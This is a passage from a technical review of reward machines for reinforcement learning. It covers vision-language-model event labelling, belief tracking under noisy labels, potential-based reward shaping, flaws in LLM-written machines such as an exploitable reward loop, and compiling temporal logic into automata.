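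Reliable detection wasn't enough in DrawerWorld. An arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so the classifier detects no lift and the machine gives no reward. Li and colleagues therefore train a second network on the same data to estimate how close the agent is to making each event true or false. For combined conditions, they use the lowest estimate for "and" and the highest for "or", and the agent gets extra reward for moving closer. Without this extra reward, the agent scored zero on all three DrawerWorld tasks. The "and" rule is inherently too optimistic. An agent standing between a red object and a green one is close to both, so the rule also rates it as close to "red and green", although no object is both.

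Detection is easier in these experiments than it would be with a camera. GeoGrid's "images" are 8 × 8 arrays that already encode each cell's colour and shape, and DrawerWorld's observations are lists of object positions. More importantly, the labels came from a labeling function that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. The method therefore uses access to the simulator to label the data rather than to train the agent. They say that people could annotate the data instead, but the GeoGrid set has about 500,000 steps with five labels each. A set labelled by people would have to be far smaller, and the experiments don't test how small it could be.

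### Asking a vision-language model

Parac and Ardon replace the hand-written labels with answers from a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B. For each recorded episode and each event, they give the model a description of the scene, a question such as "Is the drawer open?", two reference images (one where the event holds and one where it doesn't) and the frames of the episode in order. The model describes the visual evidence and then answers yes or no for each frame. In a 3D room where the events are pickups, they instead ask in which frame an object disappears, then move the answer to the nearest moment when the agent tried to pick something up.

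Calling such a large model at every training step would be too slow, so they train a small network on its answers and use that as the labeling function. The network resembles Li and colleagues' classifier, except that its training labels come from the large model. In GeoGrid, agents that learned by interacting with the environment did as well with this network as with a classifier trained on true labels.

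The model is asked about single events because it is poor at judging a whole task from images that don't show the task's history. Parac and Ardon tested this on "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", where a frame doesn't show whether the agent has already visited the triangle. They gave the model the frames of successful episodes in random order and asked how far along the task each frame was. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. When they split the episodes at the detected visit to the triangle and asked about each half separately, the correlation rose to 0.99. Splitting the question made hardly any difference for a task with alternatives but no sequence ("reach a red object or a triangle"), so the reward machine helps mainly by keeping track of which events have already happened.

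The model's accuracy at detecting events varies widely. In GeoGrid its answers were 99.6% accurate, and the small network trained on them was nearly perfect because the occasional errors averaged out. The results for the robot scenes are below. The false-positive rates are calculated from the precision, recall and frequency that Parac and Ardon publish for each event.

| Event | Detected when true | Reported when false | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
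|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98% | 1% | 98% | 48% |
| Window unlocked | 96% | 2% | 97% | 46% |
| Drawer open | 90% | 33% | 75% | 68% |
| Window fully open | 40% | 30% | 59% | 64% |
| Cube in drawer | 98% | under 1% | 99% | 83% |

The locks are easy because a locked handle is red. For the window, the model does worse than a program that always answers "no". Training the small network on these answers didn't help (58% accuracy), which suggests that the errors are systematic, since training can average out random mistakes but not a consistent misreading of what an open window looks like. The accuracy is low even though the scene description explains where the window's handle sits when open and when closed, and the question warns that a partly open window doesn't count.

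Labelling also takes a lot of computation. Labelling the robot data took about 70 GPU-hours, or 14 for each of the five events, while training one policy on it took about four. A shared vocabulary saves computation here because four tasks use the same labels. If events were invented for each task, as in ARM-FM, every new event name would require another pass over the data.

### Tracking the machine's state when labels are wrong

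A single wrong label can cause a lasting error. If the labeling function wrongly reports `at_goal`, the machine moves to its final state and gives the full reward, and later correct labels can't undo this. Li and colleagues treat their classifier's output as true. Parac and Ardon instead keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the machine might be in, and give the policy that belief rather than a single state.

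After each image, they update the belief with a quantity $C[u,u',\tilde{L}]$, the probability that the machine goes from state $u$ to state $u'$ and that the detector reports the label $\tilde{L}$. Here a label means the full set of events that hold, and $L$ is the true one:

$$C[u,u',\tilde{L}] = \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta(u,L)=u']\; P(\tilde{L} \mid L).$$

The sum runs over every label $L$ that could be true. $P(L \mid u)$ is the probability of that label when the machine is in state $u$. The middle factor is 1 if $L$ sends the machine from $u$ to $u'$ and 0 otherwise. $P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$ is the probability that the detector reports $\tilde{L}$ when the true label is $L$. It is computed from two rates for each event: the true-positive rate, which is how often the detector reports the event when it holds, and the false-positive rate, which is how often it reports the event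 when it doesn't. The new belief in $u'$ is the sum over all $u$ of the old belief in $u$ times $C[u,u',\tilde{L}]$, rescaled so that the beliefs sum to 1.

Parac and Ardon work through an example in GeoGrid, where the machine finishes as soon as the agent reaches a red object. The detector has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 for all five events. At each step, the agent is on an empty cell with probability 58/64 and on each of the six objects with probability 1/64. The machine is certainly in its initial state when the detector reports only "red".

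| What is true | Probability beforehand | Chance of the report "red" alone | Product | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cell | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.041 | 0.0369 | stays |
| A red object | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.077 | 0.0024 | finishes |
| A green or blue object | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² = 0.0005 | 0.00003 | stays |

The belief that the machine has finished is 0.0024 divided by the sum of the products, or about 6%. Treating the label as certainly correct would have made it 100%. Every object has a shape as well as a colour, so a detector that reports only "red" must have either reported the colour by mistake or missed the shape. Empty cells are so common that a mistaken report of red is much more likely. If the detector reports "red" and "circle" together, the same calculation gives 84%.

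Much of this result depends on the rule about shapes. A filter that used only the rarity of red objects and the "red" answer would arrive at 37%. One that started with red and not red equally likely would arrive at 95%. Independent Belief Updating, the older scheme that Parac and Ardon compare against, uses this kind of flat starting assumption.

The choice of vocabulary matters for detecting events in a way that it doesn't for writing reward machines. With separate events for colours and shapes, the answer about one can be used to check the answer about the other. The six whole-object events that the language model proposed for GeoGrid would not allow this check. Parac and Ardon trained their agents only with the expert's vocabulary.

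At each step, Parac and Ardon give the agent the change in the total reward that the machine is expected, under the current belief, to have given so far. If finishing is worth 1, the lone "red" earns the agent 0.06, which it loses if later images lower the belief. When the belief is certain at every step, this reward equals the machine's ordinary reward.

The machine's structure also imposes constraints. A locked drawer can't open, so the machine for opening it has a separate "unlocked" stage. While the machine is in the locked stage, the label "drawer open" has a prior probability of zero, so a false report of it has no effect on the filter. If the constraint were wrong, true reports would have no effect either.

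A language model can supply these probabilities too. It classifies each event as lasting or momentary and answers, for every state, whether the event is true on arrival and whether one action could change it. The resulting probabilities matched the expert's in 119 of 120 runs, but only because the researchers set the small constant for "unlikely but possible" to match the expert, at 0.005 for the robot and 0.116 for the other two environments.

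### How much the belief helps

Parac and Ardon trained agents on recorded robot data with each way of tracking the machine's state, and separately with true labels. Each figure is a success rate averaged over five runs.

| Task | Labels taken at face value | Independent Belief Updating | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
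| Cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In three tasks the full belief did as well as true labels, which is surprising given how badly the model recognises an open window. The rewards for opening it must be wrong at many steps, but an agent that learns from a million recorded transitions presumably needs them to be right only on average. The comparison somewhat favours the belief because the two simpler methods used machines without the extra "unlocked" stages, so part of the gain may come from the machine and not from the filter. In GeoGrid and the 3D room, where labels were reliable, all the methods did about equally well.

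Close+Lock is the exception, with 0.53 against 0.97 for true labels. Parac and Ardon attribute this to the poor detection of closed drawers and windows, and the error rates above may explain why it hurts here and not in the opening task. When the window is fully open, the model answers "not open" 60% of the time. In the opening task, the machine must first pass through the "unlocked" stage, which is detected reliably. Close+Lock starts with the window open and unlocked, so the machine can wrongly register the window as closed right away. The robot can also press the lock buttons while the window is still open, which would be detected as success.

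But the labels don't fully explain the result, because the agent reached 0.92 with the same rewards and a different algorithm for learning from recorded data, Flow Q-Learning. Flow Q-Learning did worse than the original algorithm on both cube tasks (0.61 and 0.47).

Parac and Ardon also added errors to true labels in GeoGrid by flipping each label with a fixed probability, in the training data and when testing the agent. In one task, Logic, the agent must visit all six objects in an order set by colour. The other task, Safety, forbids triangles.

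| Labels flipped | Logic, face value | Logic, full belief | Safety, face value | Safety, full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

At a 2% error rate, about five of the 235 labels in an average 47-step recorded episode would be wrong. An agent that treated every label as correct at that rate had the wrong machine state at some point in 46% of Logic episodes. Using a belief without good prior probabilities can be worse than using none. Independent Belief Updating failed completely on Logic at error rates of 2% and above, though on Safety it did better than treating every label as correct.

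The GeoGrid flips suit the full belief because they are independent, as the formula assumes. A vision-language model that misreads a window in one frame, however, will probably misread it in the next. In the robot data, the model labelled only every tenth frame and a program filled in the gaps, so a single mistake lasts for several steps and the filter counts it as new evidence each time. The robot results are therefore a better guide than the GeoGrid results to how well the method can work with real labels.

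The filter also needs the true- and false-positive rates, which Parac and Ardon estimate by comparing the model's answers with true labels on a small set of trajectories. A simulator can provide these labels automatically, but with a real robot, a person would have to watch some episodes and mark every event, so RM-VLM reduces manual labelling but doesn't eliminate it.

Estimates of the detector's error rates needn't be precise when errors are rare. On Logic with a 2% flip rate, assuming half the true rate left success at 0.79, and assuming twice the true rate lowered it only to 0.77. At a 5% flip rate, assuming half the true rate gave 0.54, about the same as assuming the correct rate, but assuming twice the true rate gave 0.00. A filter that assumes too high an error rate spreads its belief over so many states that the agent learns nothing, so with only a few labelled episodes it is better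 to underestimate the rate.

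## The reward on each transition and whether it preserves the task

An agent can still learn the wrong behaviour from a machine with the right states and a reliable labeling function, because it maximises the total reward on the transitions. In ARM-FM, the language model sets these rewards, while in RM-VLM the prompt fixes them and a program computes any extra reward.

### How the numbers get chosen

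ARM-FM prompts the language model for dense rewards that don't allow reward hacking, but the prompts give no scale, formula or discount factor, only an X where each value should go.

GPT-4o sets the transition rewards to round numbers between 0.1 and 1.5, which mostly increase towards the end of the task. The penalty for losing a key usually equals the reward for picking it up. But in BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent moves a ball away from a door, unlocks the door and fetches a box, the reward is 0.2 for picking up the key and −0.3 for losing it. An untrained agent that picks up the key and drops it at random therefore gets a net reward of −0.1 each time. This could teach it to avoid the key, although Creus Castanyer and colleagues' agents still learned the task.

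The penalties are meant to stop the agent from collecting reward by repeating a loop. If DoorKey's machine went back to its first state when the agent dropped the key but gave no penalty, the agent could get 0.2 every two steps by picking the key up and dropping it. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever would give a return of $0.2/(1-0.99^2) \approx 10$, while the machine gives at most 1.5 for solving the puzzle. In a well-known 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting that reward.

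### Potential-based shaping

There is a standard way to add reward without this risk. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is that the extra terms cancel when added up over an episode of $T$ steps:

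$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every terminal state has a potential of zero, the discounted shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The sum is the same in an endless episode, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies can't change.

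According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, adding a reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in hand-written shaping to such rewards. Rescaling the whole reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

In a reward machine, the potential can depend on the machine state alone. Ignoring discounting, this gives a quick test for the intermediate rewards. They must add up to the same amount along every route between two states, and to zero around every loop.

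### ARM-FM's weaker guarantee

Creus Castanyer and colleagues don't require the model's rewards to have this form. Their Proposition 1 sets two conditions:

- No loop in the machine has a positive total reward.
- The reward for entering a final state is greater than the total of any trajectory that doesn't reach one.

According to the proposition, if both conditions hold, a policy that is optimal for the machine's reward is also optimal for the original task, which gives a reward only at the goal. In the proof sketch, the loop condition keeps an agent from gaining reward by repeating a loop, and the large final reward then makes reaching the goal the best thing to do. The intermediate rewards therefore act as potential-based shaping, according to the sketch.

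That last step doesn't follow. The conditions do ensure that the best policy finishes the task if the environment is deterministic, there is no discounting, and there are no penalties on the way to the goal. But with a discount factor, the original task also rewards finishing quickly, and intermediate rewards can change which route is best. An example is DoorKey's machine in a hypothetical level with two keys, where a reward at step $k$ counts for $0.99^k$ of its value.

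| Route | Key | Door | Goal | Value with a reward of 1 at the goal only | Value with the machine's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near key | step 1 | step 42 | step 52 | 0.593 | 0.988 |
| Far key | step 21 | step 40 | step 50 | 0.605 | 0.968 |

The machine meets both conditions, but it makes the slower route optimal because the agent gets its 0.2 for the key twenty steps earlier. This is still true if the environment adds a reward of 1 at the goal. The loss is only two steps in fifty, and the agent has no such choice in the real DoorKey, which has one key. Toro Icarte and colleagues found a similar short-sightedness in one of their methods, which trains a separate policy for each transition. The agent went to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would have made the whole trip to the office shorter.

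The proposition also considers only the machine's reward, although the agents train on the sum of the machine's and the environment's rewards. Its loop condition rules out tasks that are meant to repeat, such as running laps, where a loop should have positive reward.

### DoorKey with discounting

DoorKey's machine gives +0.2 for the key and −0.2 for dropping it, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe as a zero-sum cycle. With their discount factor of 0.99 it is not quite zero. An agent that picks up the key and drops it on the next step gets $0.2 - 0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.002$. If it holds the key for $k$ steps each time and takes $j$ steps to pick it up again, repeating this forever is worth

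$$\frac{0.2\,(1-\gamma^{k})}{1-\gamma^{k+j}}.$$

The fraction is always below 0.2, because $\gamma^{k+j}$ is smaller than $\gamma^k$. The fastest loop, with $k=j=1$, is worth about 0.10. An agent that picks up the key and keeps it already has 0.2 and can still open the door, so looping is never better than keeping the key.

Potential-based shaping would remove even the 0.002. To stay close to GPT-4o's numbers, the potential could be 0 without the key, 0.2 with it, 0.5 once the door is open and 0 at the end, with a separate task reward of 1 at the goal.

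| What happens | GPT-4o's reward | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks up the key | +0.2 | +0.198 |
| Each further step with the key | 0 | −0.002 |
| Agent drops the key | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Agent opens the door | +0.3 | +0.295 |
| Each further step with the door open | 0 | −0.005 |
| Agent reaches the goal | +1.0 | +0.5 |

With small penalties for waiting, the rewards for picking up and dropping the key now cancel exactly, however long the agent holds it. The larger difference is at the goal, where the shaped version subtracts the 0.5 it gave earlier. GPT-4o's machine never subtracts it, which is why it can favour the near key in the two-key level.

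### A loop that pays in Meta-World

Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that all their machines have no positive cycles. The one they print for Meta-World's robot-arm tasks does have one. These are its transitions, leaving out the "else" loops:

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (start) | gripper near the object | u1 | +0.20 |
| u0 | object grasped | u2 | +0.40 |
| u1 (near) | object grasped | u2 | +0.40 |
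| u1 | gripper no longer near | u0 | −0.20 |
| u2 (grasped) | grasp lost | u0 | −0.40 |
| u2 | object near the goal | u3 | +0.80 |
| u3 (near the goal) | object no longer near the goal | u2 | −0.80 |
| u2 or u3 | success | u4 | +1.50 |

An agent that approaches the object, grasps it and lets go earns 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = +0.20 and is back in u0. The gripper is presumably still near the object, so the next step can earn the 0.20 again. Losing the grasp sends the machine back two stages, but the penalty cancels the reward for only one of them. Even without this loop, the agent gets 0.60 for reaching u2 through u1 and 0.40 for going there directly, so no potential function can produce these rewards.

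How much the loop is worth depends on how fast the arm can repeat it. Suppose the approach and the grasp each take one step, the release comes on the last step of a loop of $n$ steps, and the episode never ends. With Creus Castanyer and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth

$$V(n) = \frac{0.2 + 0.4\gamma - 0.4\gamma^{\,n-1}}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

| Behaviour | Discounted machine reward |
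|---|---|
| 3-step loop, forever | 6.9 |
| 10-step loop, forever | 2.4 |
| 30-step loop, forever | 1.1 |
| One delivery at one step per stage | 2.8 |
| One delivery with 20 steps to near the goal and 10 more to success | 2.3 |

A loop of eight steps or fewer has a higher value than even the fastest delivery, which happens at a speed no real arm could match. A ten-step loop is still slightly better than the slower delivery. Ending the episode after 300 steps would change little, since it lowers the value of a loop by only about 5%.

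These figures leave out the environment's own reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues replaced Meta-World's usual dense reward with a sparse one, whose size they don't give. If the environment gives a reward of 1 once, on success, the fastest delivery is worth 3.8 and only loops of up to five steps are worth more. If it instead gives 1 on every step while the object stays at the goal, delivery is worth up to about 100 and the loop is irrelevant.

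Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no agent that exploited the loop, and on most of the robot tasks their agents succeeded more often than agents trained on the sparse reward alone. One likely reason is that an arm that has just learned to grasp immediately loses 0.40 if it lets go and gains 0.80 if it moves the object to the goal, while looping gives more reward only in the long run. The results don't settle whether agents would exploit the loop, though, because a plot of success rates can't distinguish an arm stuck in the loop from one that failed to learn. The rewards used in training may also differ from the printed ones, as they must have in Craftium, and a person had rescaled the Meta-World rewards by hand.

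An easy repair is to make losing the grasp lead to u1 instead of u0, or to set the reward to 0.60 for the direct grasp and −0.60 for losing it. A short program that adds up the rewards around every loop would have found the fault in a machine this small.

### When the final reward is too small

The other condition, on the final reward, fails more often. This table covers all six machines in the appendix of *ARM-FM*, with Craftium's rewards moved to the transitions evidently intended for them.

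| Machine | Most profitable loop | Total before the final transition | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 |
| KeyCorridor | none | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Craftium | none | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta-World | +0.2 | 1.4 without looping | 1.5 |

Only DoorKey and BlockedUnlockPickup meet both conditions. KeyCorridor's final reward is 0.05 less than its intermediate rewards combined, and Craftium gives less for the diamond than for the wood, stone and iron together. This is probably harmless because neither machine has a loop, so the agent can collect each intermediate reward only once, and it does so on the way to the goal. An agent that stops in KeyCorridor with 0.55 gives up the remaining 0.5 and gains nothing. The condition would matter if collecting the intermediate rewards made finishing less likely,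 for example by using up something the agent needed later.

A more serious problem in UnlockToUnlock and KeyCorridor is that the machines' final states come too early. In UnlockToUnlock, the agent passes through two locked doors to a room with a ball. Entering the room earns 0.3 and ends the machine's task, while picking up the ball would have earned 1.0. The agent will normally enter the room before it can pick up the ball, so it normally misses the larger reward. KeyCorridor's machine finishes when the agent opens the red door, although the goal lies beyond it. GPT-4o wrote a `reached_goal` function for this machine, but no transition uses it.

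In both puzzles the agent has to learn the last part from the environment's own reward. That appears to have happened in UnlockToUnlock, where Creus Castanyer and colleagues' training curves show the agent learning to collect the machine's full reward before its success rate rises sharply. If the environment's reward of 1 counts towards the final reward, both machines also meet the condition. Adding the two rewards is therefore safer than using the machine's reward alone, but only where the environment can already detect success.

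### Computing the shaping from the machine

Parac and colleagues give the language model almost no choice over rewards. Their prompt sets the reward to 0 for intermediate transitions, 1 for reaching the accepting state and −1 for leaving it again. For a task that repeats, each completed cycle earns 1. A program then computes a potential from the machine and adds the shaping reward.

The program uses value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the value of each state by working backwards from the rewards. It treats the machine as a small decision problem of its own, in which the agent can pick any transition out of its current state:

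$$v(u) = \max_{u \to u'} \gamma_{RM}\,\big(r + v(u')\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward on the transition from $u$ to $u'$, and terminal states have a value of 0. The program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The machine's discount factor $\gamma_{RM}$ is 0.9, lower than the agent's 0.99, because one transition takes many steps in the environment.

For DoorKey's four states, with a reward of 1 for the last transition, this gives values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 0. With these as the potential and the agent's discount factor of 0.99, the shaping reward is $0.99 \times 0.81 - 0.729 = 0.073$ for picking up the key, 0.081 for opening the door and −0.088 for dropping the key. Each step without progress gives between −0.009 and −0.007. An agent that picks up the key and then drops it loses 0.0145 over the two steps after discounting, the same as if it had stood still.

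Picking up the key earns an immediate reward because $\gamma_{RM}$ is lower than 0.99. If $\gamma_{RM}$ were also 0.99, the reward would be exactly zero, since the higher value of the next state would only make up for the step of delay. The agent would still have the same optimal policy.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this use of value iteration, but their potential is minus the value. Both discount factors are 0.9. In their example, the agent must bring coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration, which ends the episode. The states before and after the agent gets the coffee have potentials of −0.9 and −1. The agent therefore earns 0.09 for every step that leaves it without coffee and 0.1 for every step once it has some, which encourages it to get the coffee early. Breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1.0 in shaping reward, because all terminal states must have the same potential,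 good or bad. This is harmless because of the cancellation. The discounted shaping reward adds up to 0.9 whether the agent breaks a decoration on its first step, delivers the coffee or wanders forever, so only the task's own reward of 1 for the delivery makes a difference.

With a positive sign, the agent loses 0.9 or 1.0 for the same accident. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried both signs and found that the positive one also worked and made the rewards easier to interpret. Parac and colleagues use the positive sign.

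The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how soon an agent finds it. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in Toro Icarte and colleagues' grid worlds, but it made every method worse when one network had to learn all the coloured-ball tasks. Parac and colleagues saw an effect of this kind when they made the potential more detailed. In one variant of RM-VLM, a vision-language model estimates how close the agent is to triggering the next transition, as a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the potential becomes

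$$\max_{u \to u'} \big[(1-p)\,v(u) + p\,\big(r + \gamma\,v(u')\big)\big].$$

This is still a potential, so even bad estimates leave the optimal policy unchanged in theory. In practice, on the GeoGrid task of visiting three triangles in order, the estimates sped up early learning, but their errors could lower final performance.

Shaping also preserves whatever the machine rewards, including its mistakes. If the model put the accepting state at the red door in KeyCorridor, Parac and colleagues' program would compute a correct potential for opening the red door. Shaping would not remove a loop that yields reward either, but value iteration can expose one. On the printed Meta-World machine, with a discount factor of 0.99, value iteration gives the start state a value of 6.9 and rates letting go of the object as the best move after grasping it.

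## Writing the automaton directly or compiling it from temporal logic

In the methods so far, the language model writes states and transitions, or steps that a program turns into them. It could instead write one logical formula that describes which traces complete the task, and a standard algorithm could build the automaton from it. Camacho and colleagues showed in 2019 how to convert such formulas into reward machines. They intended the method for human programmers, but it works the same way whoever writes the formula.

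The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time. A formula combines events with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\lnot$) and four operators:

- $X\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at the next step;
- $F\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step;
- $G\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step;
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds at some point, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

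The original form of LTL describes infinite traces. Episodes end, so reward functions can use LTLf, a variant that evaluates the same operators on finite traces.

### One task written both ways

Take the GeoGrid task "reach red, then blue, never touch a triangle". As a formula, it is

$$F(\text{red} \land X F\,\text{blue}) \land G\,\lnot\text{triangle}.$$

The $X$ means that blue has to come strictly after red. One way to compile the formula is formula progression, which repeatedly rewrites it into whatever remains to be satisfied. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to build automata one state at a time. The first state is the whole formula. If the agent reaches red, only "eventually blue, and never a triangle" remains, which is the second state. If it touches a triangle,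 it can no longer satisfy the formula. Remainders that mean the same thing share a state, and a state is accepting if the trace could end there with the formula satisfied.

| State | What remains to be satisfied | Transitions | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | $F(\text{red} \land X F\,\text{blue}) \land G\,\lnot\text{triangle}$ | red without triangle → q1; triangle → q3 | no |
| q1 | $F\,\text{blue} \land G\,\lnot\text{triangle}$ | blue without triangle → q2; triangle → q3 | no |
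| q2 | $G\,\lnot\text{triangle}$ | triangle → q3 | yes |
| q3 | false | none | no |

Any other input leaves the state unchanged.

Camacho and colleagues turn this DFA into a reward machine by pairing the formula $\varphi$ with a reward $r$, written $(r : \varphi)$. The agent receives $r$ at every step where the trace so far satisfies $\varphi$, so each transition into an accepting state carries $r$. For several pairs, the machine is the product of their DFAs, and their rewards are added on each transition.

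Because the pair $(1 : \varphi)$ gives its reward at every step, the agent gets 1 for reaching blue and another 1 for every step it then spends in q2. In an endless episode with a discount factor of 0.99, that is worth 100 at the moment of completion, though the task's writer presumably meant 1. Camacho and colleagues avoid this in their coffee task by adding a clause that allows the agent to be in the office with coffee only at the final step. The equivalent clause here is $G(\text{red} \to G(\text{blue} \leftrightarrow \text{final}))$, where "final" is true only at the last step of the trace. It works because no object is both red and blue. The compiled automaton still has four states, but q2 now leads to q3 whatever happens next, so the agent gets the reward once. Ending the episode at q2 has the same effect.

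For the direct route, the format that Parac and Ardon prescribe in their prompt lists each transition as a start state, an end state, a condition and a reward. A correct machine needs four lines:

```
(u0, u1, red & ~triangle, 0)
(u0, uR, triangle, 0)
(u1, uA, blue & ~triangle, 1)
(u1, uR, triangle, 0)
```

Reaching uA (accepting) or uR (rejecting) ends the episode. Until then, this machine gives the same rewards as the compiled one.

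The two versions do differ on what "never" means. In the direct machine, the ban on triangles ends when the agent reaches blue. In the formula, it lasts as long as the trace does, and on an unending trace $G\,\lnot\text{triangle}$ is never settled, because a triangle could always come later. LTL2Action, an earlier method that Abate and colleagues use as a baseline, rewards the agent only when the remaining formula has become "true". With this formula, its agent would never get any reward. A formula that matches the direct machine exactly is

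$$\lnot\text{triangle}\;U\;\big(\text{red} \land \lnot\text{triangle} \land X(\lnot\text{triangle}\;U\;(\text{blue} \land \lnot\text{triangle}))\big),$$

which is a lot harder to read than the four lines.

### A slip in each

Suppose the model misplaces a bracket and writes $F(\text{red} \land X F(\text{blue} \land G\,\lnot\text{triangle}))$, so the ban on triangles starts only when the agent reaches blue. Suppose also that a model writing the machine directly omits the last line, so triangles do nothing in u1. This table shows the reward for five short episodes, counting only the first completion.

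| What the agent touches, in order | Intended | Misplaced bracket | Missing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| green triangle, red circle, blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red circle, green triangle, blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| red triangle, blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red circle, blue triangle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on the formula with the misplaced bracket would walk over triangles whenever they were on its way, while one trained on the incomplete machine would avoid them only until it reached red, then take the shortest path to blue.

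A syntax check would catch neither error, since both results are well formed. The bracket error does more damage, but it is visible in the compiled automaton, which has only three states and no dead end. The missing line is a mistake that becomes more likely as tasks grow, because a directly written machine with eight stages needs eight separate lines for the ban, while the formula states it once.

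### What the compiler guarantees

Camacho and colleagues prove that the compiled machine gives exactly the rewards that the pairs specify on every trace. Compiling therefore rules out malformed machines, such as the printed Craftium machine and some of those in Parac and Ardon's tests.

A compiled machine also has a transition for every input in every state. Three events have eight combinations, so a four-state machine needs 32 transitions, and the compiler derives all of them from the formula. In the direct formats, the machine stays in its current state on any input that isn't listed. This saves a lot of writing, but a forgotten transition looks the same as a deliberate choice to stay in that state.

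However, compiling only guarantees that the automaton matches the formula, so the formula with the misplaced bracket would still compile. Programs can easily detect some mistakes in a formula. Spot, a widely used compiler for LTL, can check whether any trace satisfies a formula and whether two formulas mean the same thing. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators write LTLf formulas and uses automata theory to reason about what they mean, on the grounds that a single model has no check on its own blind spots. A program can also decide whether two directly written automata accept the same traces, provided they use the same events.

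### What each can express

Reward machines can express everything that LTLf can, as Li and colleagues note, but not the other way round. The textbook example is "the switch has been pressed an even number of times". An automaton needs two states for this, "even" and "odd", and each press moves it from one to the other. No LTLf formula can express it, because every formula has some number $N$ beyond which further consecutive repeats of the same stretch of events don't change whether the formula holds, whereas every press changes whether the count is even.

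This limit affects one of Parac and Ardon's GeoGrid tasks, "repeatedly go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle". The machine has three states in a ring and gives a reward of 1 for each completed cycle. Suppose the agent has just visited red and then makes two laps in reverse order: blue, green, red, blue, green, red. On the first lap, only green counts as progress. On the second, blue completes the cycle and red starts a new one. The next blue triangle therefore earns a reward only if the agent has made an odd number of reverse laps, and no finite set of LTLf pairs can reproduce that.

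LTL can express "visit all three infinitely often" on infinite traces, but an agent can satisfy this by repeatedly visiting all three in any order. Compiling such formulas requires a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if the trace passes through accepting states infinitely often. Abate and colleagues train agents on a variant of these automata and give a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state.

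Regular expressions and linear dynamic logic on finite traces are richer than LTLf and can express exactly what DFAs can. Camacho and colleagues list both, though they find the syntax of linear dynamic logic less intuitive than that of LTLf. A language model could write in either language and leave a compiler to build the automaton. Neither this route nor writing the automaton directly can handle unbounded counting, because both produce a finite automaton.

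### Size after compilation

A short formula can produce a large machine. The coloured-ball task with 27 states is one line:

$$F(\text{red} \land X F\,\text{green}) \land F(\text{blue} \land X F\,\text{cyan}) \land F(\text{magenta} \land X F\,\text{yellow}).$$

Each part compiles to a three-state automaton, and the compiler takes the product of these automata. Parac and Ardon's program does the same with sub-task machines, so their method has this advantage while still writing the automata directly.

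In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length $n$, roughly as $2^{2^n}$. Practical formulas usually produce far smaller automata, but these can still be large. In one family of tasks that Abate and colleagues use, the agent must complete one of six four-letter sequences while avoiding one letter throughout. The automata for these tasks average 1,072 states and 6,414 transitions. A language model could write the formula in a few lines, but writing the automaton directly would be impractical.

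An agent may not need the whole automaton. SemLTL, Abate and colleagues' method, constructs a state only when the agent reaches it, about seven per episode on these tasks. Its agents succeeded in 91% of episodes, while DeepLTL, which searches the full automaton for a plan, failed to choose even one action within ten minutes. The formulas came from templates, with no language model involved, so this is evidence about running large compiled automata, not about producing them from a description. Building states on demand also doesn't suit CRM, which creates a hypothetical record for every machine state. CRM would need the full list of states and would produce about a thousand records per step.

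### Reward values and lost keys

A formula on its own has no reward values, and the single pair $(1 : \varphi)$ rewards only completion.

Losing a key is less of a problem for LTL than one might expect. A formula for DoorKey is

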